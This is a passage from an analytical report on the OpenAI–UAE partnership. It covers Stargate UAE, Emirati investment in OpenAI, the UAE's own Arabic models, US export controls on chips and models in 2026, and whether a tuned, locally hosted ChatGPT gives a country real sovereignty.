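The quarrel was about how governments may use a model, whereas the Emirati reports concern the content of its answers. A company could refuse to let its model be used for surveillance and still accept a political line in a chatbot for civil servants, or do the opposite. But any supplier thinking of refusing a government's terms will have noticed that Claude was missing when ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil. Anthropic sued over the designation, and in late August a judge ruled that the department had acted unlawfully.

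## Who depends on whom

Whether OpenAI could refuse the UAE a ChatGPT that follows a political line depends on what each would lose if their partnership ended. The UAE has money, energy and a site for one of the largest data centre projects outside the United States, while OpenAI has better models than the UAE has built. But the US government can delay both the chips the UAE needs and the models OpenAI wants to sell.

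### Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the plan as based on an agreement between the two governments, with G42 leading a group that includes American partners. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank.

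A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the entire UAE does now, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Few governments could set aside that much electricity for one industry.

A national chatbot would need very little of the data center's capacity. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, estimated that one megawatt could support a mid-sized national-language model for a whole country, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts could run 200 such models. Serving every Emirati ministry and company with the most advanced models would take much more, but the project is also meant for customers abroad. OpenAI wrote that the project could provide computing within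 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

OpenAI therefore gets computing close to many of its users, but it also has other sources. In October 2025 Altman said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing, so Stargate UAE would be about 3% of the total.

In December 2025, the builders expected to complete the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By June, the expected opening was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. This may be a short delay, or the time between finishing the building and starting the machines.

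The later phases are less certain because of the war that began in February 2026, when American and Israeli airstrikes led Iran to attack Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. In September, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, said that the later data centres would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering putting some underground or inside mountains, but expected the first phase to continue, with extra protection, at its site near an air base used by American troops. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

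The war makes the UAE a less attractive host, since Gulf states had long advertised themselves as safe places for foreign business. It also shows that the UAE takes on physical risk by hosting American technology, a risk that a purely financial account of the partnership would leave out.

### ChatGPT "nationwide"

When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, it said that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". This is hard to interpret, because people there could already use ChatGPT. IEEE ComSoc reported that an enhanced version would be free across the country, and attributed this to OpenAI. But OpenAI mentioned neither an enhanced version nor a price in its announcement, and said only that people across the country would be able to access its technology.

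Malta's later agreement is much clearer than the Emirati announcement about what citizens get and for how long. The announcement also doesn't cover fine-tuning or local speech law, so it is not early evidence of the government version.

### Emirati money in OpenAI

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42, has invested in OpenAI repeatedly. It was also one of the four initial funders of Stargate in the United States in January 2025.

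| Date | Transaction | Total and valuation of OpenAI | Emirati part |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sale of shares by current and former employees | $6.6 billion at $500 billion | MGX was one of at least five buyers |
| March 2026 | Funding round | $122 billion at $852 billion | MGX was one of the co-leaders |
| October 2026 | Funding round under negotiation | Up to $30 billion at $1.25 trillion | UAE investors and the American firm Coatue were to lead |

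In the October 2025 sale, described in Ghaffary's *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025), the buyers paid employees, so OpenAI received no new money. OpenAI did raise new money in the March round. It named MGX as a co-leader (OpenAI, 2026), but the largest backers were Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. About $10 billion came from a group of investors led by MGX and four others, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). If MGX invested only through that group, it contributed less than 8% of the round.

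The UAE was more important to the autumn talks. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 5 October that OpenAI was asking Emirati funds and the American investment company BlackRock for $30 billion. Three weeks later, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation. Unnamed sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing, which suggests that OpenAI wanted the money but could have managed without it.

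Even if Emirati investors supplied the whole $30 billion, they would own only about 2.4% of the company at that valuation. A stake that small would not normally let an investor dictate how a product behaves, and no known source says that MGX has tried. Any influence is more likely to come from OpenAI's expectation that it will need to ask them for money again. The March round closed less than two months after Semafor's report on the government version, so the same small group of officials and executives was dealing with OpenAI as both investors and customers.

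The May 2025 agreement also included Emirati investment in OpenAI's American data centres, but OpenAI did not say how much. The $1.4 trillion mentioned in the same announcement is the total the UAE has promised to invest in the United States.

Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that MGX has raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors for an AI fund with money in both OpenAI and its rival xAI, the company behind Grok. Abu Dhabi would therefore keep a stake in American AI if it fell out with OpenAI, but damaging OpenAI would also reduce the value of Abu Dhabi's own shares in the company.

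### What the UAE could use instead

The UAE has spent years building its own language models and has several to choose from. The newest, Seraj, is a different product from Siraj, the Jordanian education assistant.

| Model | Makers | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government | Trained in Abu Dhabi from the start |
| Jais | G42's Inception, Abu Dhabi's AI university and the American chip company Cerebras | Trained around Arabic; recent versions start from scratch |
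| K2 Think | Abu Dhabi's AI university, with G42 | At first a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5; later the university's own |
| Seraj | Inception42 and Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |

*HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026) tested Falcon and Jais models against others on six office tasks in Arabic, including writing business news, solving financial problems and answering questions on Emirati law. Falcon3 and the models built specifically for Arabic, including Jais, did worse than the others. Mai and colleagues suggest this may be because these models are older, so the result is a poor guide to what Emirati developers could make today. The test did not include K2 Think or Seraj.

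The strongest open-weight model was Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters and an average score of 0.738 out of 1. It came third, so it beat at least one of the two OpenAI models tested, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3. However, the researchers had switched off extended reasoning, which probably held back models that rely on it. A model from Arabic.AI, which helped develop the test, came first with 0.826.

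The legal questions matter most for a government chatbot. The best score was 0.99 when models received the relevant statute with the question, and 0.495 when they did not. A ministry that wants correct answers about Emirati law therefore gains far more from giving a model the relevant statutes than from choosing a slightly better model, and it can give them to an open-weight model.

G42 has good commercial reasons to publicly support open models. It sells computing, and Nvidia, its partner in that campaign, sells chips, so both earn money whenever someone runs a model, regardless of who made it.

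Open models still leave the UAE exposed to foreign politics. Many of the strongest ones are Chinese, and the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology. Downloading a published Chinese model may not count as a tie, but building government services on one could antagonize the United States.

### Why a country with its own models would want ChatGPT

When Albergotti reported the UAE plan in February, Amrani wondered why the country didn't rely on its own models. The best available answer comes from the development of Seraj. Aletihad's *Inception42 launches Seraj to advance Arabic AI for government, enterprise applications* (2026) explains that Seraj's developers did not build it from scratch because they wanted to improve GPT-4.1's Arabic while keeping its reasoning and its ability in other languages. Inception42's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, said that organizations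 in the region had been "forced to choose" between those abilities and strong Arabic.

Inception42's choice of an American base for Seraj is telling because the company belongs to the group that makes Jais and has the skills to build an Arabic model from scratch. According to *Inception42 advances Arabic AI for enterprise with Seraj*, a Middle East AI News newsletter written with the help of AI, Seraj is now the main Arabic-first model on Compass, the platform that G42's subsidiary Core42 runs for customers who want sovereign AI.

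The UAE also has to keep up with competing models, so if it trains an excellent model this year, it needs a better and more expensive one next year. Tuning an American model costs much less, and the UAE can reuse most of the same examples to tune the next one. Its own models are still useful for training its engineers, as a fallback, and for showing a supplier that the country has other options.

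Seraj is also the closest product on sale to what Semafor described. It is an OpenAI model that a G42 company has adapted for government use and to handle Arabic dialects and culture better. But it is not called ChatGPT, Inception42's named partner is Microsoft, and the launch announcement doesn't mention a political outlook or speech restrictions. The resemblance makes it plausible that the two projects are related, but doesn't establish that they are.

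The developers used what they call mid-training, in which a model learns from large collections of documents after pre-training and before post-training. This is more like the experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which Chinese text changed a model's account of China's government, than ordinary fine-tuning would be. The developers say they chose the documents carefully and included "cultural knowledge" and "safety scenarios", but in the UAE either category could include political material. Comparing Seraj's answers with those of the ordinary GPT-4.1 would show what the adaptation changed.

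### Washington's control over chips

The UAE needs Nvidia's most advanced chips for Stargate UAE, and Nvidia needs a US government licence to export them. Washington had earlier restricted such exports because of the UAE's close ties to China, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. The May 2025 deal relaxed these restrictions. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, and G42's chips come with conditions on how the company uses them.

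Each licence covers a set number of specified chips. Once installed, the chips would keep working for years even if Washington refused the next licence. But newer generations soon outperform them, and nearly all of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts of capacity still needs chips. The UAE therefore has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington while the campus is being built.

Training national models such as Falcon and K2 Think takes advanced chips too, so it leaves this dependence in place.

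### When Washington restricted the models

In June 2026 the US government extended its control from chips to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company without a new general regulation. This one applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

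Anthropic said this left it no choice but to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, Fortune (2026) reported. Its less powerful models stayed available. Anthropic also asked Amazon, which sold access to the models through its cloud service, to revoke that access "for all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Customers who had bought the models through Amazon therefore lost them too.

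By 30 June the Commerce Department had authorised Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. A newer Fable model is on public sale today, so the restriction was temporary.

On 26 June, OpenAI also faced a restriction, though a milder one. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. Constantin (2026) put the number at about 20 in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, whereas press accounts say that officials approved each one. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it would keep the best tools from people who need them, including "global partners".

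The restriction ended on or shortly before 8 July, after the Commerce Department's AI testing centre ran further tests and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer its questions. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the department then cleared a wide release.

Foreign governments kept access to the OpenAI models they were already using, but had to wait up to 12 days longer for a new one, as did almost everyone else, including most American companies. Any foreign government using Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 abruptly lost access to it. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, advised companies to consider how deeply they had built such models into their tools and how they would keep operating without them. The same advice applies to a ministry that checks import permits with an American model.

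The UAE is somewhat protected by using older models, because the government's concern in June was with the most capable new ones. Seraj is based on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and OpenAI's local processing in the UAE offers only GPT-5.2. But this protection lasts only as long as the UAE accepts staying behind the newest models, and it bought from OpenAI to get the best model available.

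The US government could still restrict a model running in Abu Dhabi. The order to Anthropic covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States, so a similar order could stop a supplier from moving a model between two Emirati data centres. Switching from OpenAI to Google or xAI would not remove this risk, because the same government can restrict all three.

### Whether OpenAI could refuse

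OpenAI could do without its Emirati users. It had more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026 and earned $2 billion a month. The UAE has about 11 million people, so even if all of them used ChatGPT each week, they would be little more than 1% of its users. Losing Emirati investment and a gigawatt of computing would hurt more, but OpenAI has other sources of both.

The UAE would also have trouble punishing OpenAI for a refusal. It has already invested in OpenAI, it is building a data centre with OpenAI as a partner, and a public quarrel over censorship could annoy the US government, which licenses the export of chips to the UAE. It could buy from another American company, but that company might refuse the same request.

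OpenAI therefore seems able to refuse a political line, but it is less clear whether it would want to. By refusing, it could lose goodwill with a large investor just when it was seeking money, while quietly agreeing to a tool for civil servants would probably do it no harm until someone found out. OpenAI's published rules probably allow such a tool, so it couldn't easily tell the UAE that they prevented it from agreeing.

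American officials have used their power to keep chips from China and to test powerful models before release, but they are not known to have used it to protect Emiratis from a slanted chatbot.

### A country with less to offer

Most governments could not offer OpenAI what the UAE can. Stanciuc contrasts the $30 billion that OpenAI sought from the UAE and BlackRock with a European AI programme of 30 billion euros, of which Europe had committed about 1 billion. A small, poor country could offer much less. It may have no investment fund, no spare electricity and too few users for OpenAI to notice if it blocked ChatGPT.

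Estonia still offers OpenAI a well-organised school system in which to study learning, and a good collection of text in a small language is useful to any developer. These benefits give OpenAI reasons to be helpful, but the company can do without them if talks go badly.

The adaptations such a country could obtain depend heavily on their cost to OpenAI. Instructions in a system message and a library of national laws are cheap, so OpenAI could offer them to dozens of countries without asking for much in return. Legal restrictions on the consumer product are also cheap once OpenAI has built the means to apply them in one country. If the UAE sets a precedent, it will probably do so by making restrictions easy for OpenAI to supply elsewhere, since few other governments could demand them as forcefully. A separately tuned and regularly updated model is more expensive, so a country without money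 would probably have to wait for one.

The small country can also do much of the work itself. Gemma 4's 31 billion parameters take up about 62 gigabytes at the common size of two bytes each, so they fit on one data centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A whole civil service would need more chips, but far fewer than a Stargate project. Given the statutes with each question, such a model may be good enough for much routine legal work, though it would lag behind the best models on harder tasks.

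Another option is to buy from the UAE. Inception has announced a partnership with Tajikistan on AI in government, according to Middle East AI News. If a country like Tajikistan used Seraj, it would depend on an Emirati company, which depends on American companies, which depend on permission from the US government. Any of them could change the terms. If the model had an Emirati slant, it would also reach officials whose government had never asked for it.

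### How much sovereignty a tuned model gives

G42's companies and OpenAI both describe adapted or locally hosted American models as sovereign. Critics say control stays abroad, and the events of June 2026 strengthen their case. But sovereignty covers several kinds of control, and a tuned model provides some of them.

| Kind of control | Tuned OpenAI model | Open-weight model run at home |
|---|---|---|
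| Language and tone | Good | Good, if the country has the skills |
| Content of answers | Within OpenAI's rules | The government decides |
| Location of data | Local, where OpenAI or a partner offers it | Local |
| Continued use | OpenAI or Washington can end it | The existing copy keeps working |
| Better versions | OpenAI supplies the base model; someone must tune it again | Depends on the developer's next release |

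If sovereignty means that nobody abroad can switch off a service the state relies on, a tuned ChatGPT doesn't provide it. Calling it sovereign AI because it uses a data centre in Abu Dhabi is misleading. Local processing also adds a risk, because a government that keeps all its computing at home can lose it in an attack. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after Iran hit Amazon's data centres.

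The reply that partial control is better than none holds for a ministry that would otherwise use the ordinary ChatGPT. The ministry gains better Arabic and local data storage, and is no more exposed to Washington than before. But a country loses control if the tuned model replaces something it controlled more fully. For example, a government that closes its own AI laboratory to pay for a tuned ChatGPT has less control afterwards, even if its officials get better answers. The UAE has avoided this so far by paying for both, which few other countries can afford.

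Giving the UAE's government more control also doesn't necessarily give its people more. Emiratis can't vote out the officials who would decide what a government chatbot leaves out, and OpenAI's rules deny the government some control over content in order to protect users. Someone can reasonably want the UAE to be safe from an American shutdown without wanting its government to have unrestricted control over the chatbot's answers.

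A country's most secure asset is the material it makes for tuning the model, if the contract gives it ownership. Examples in Emirati Arabic and tests written by local experts would also work with another company's model or an open-weight one, so the country could switch faster if OpenAI or the US government withdrew the original. OpenAI and G42 haven't published the terms of their contract.
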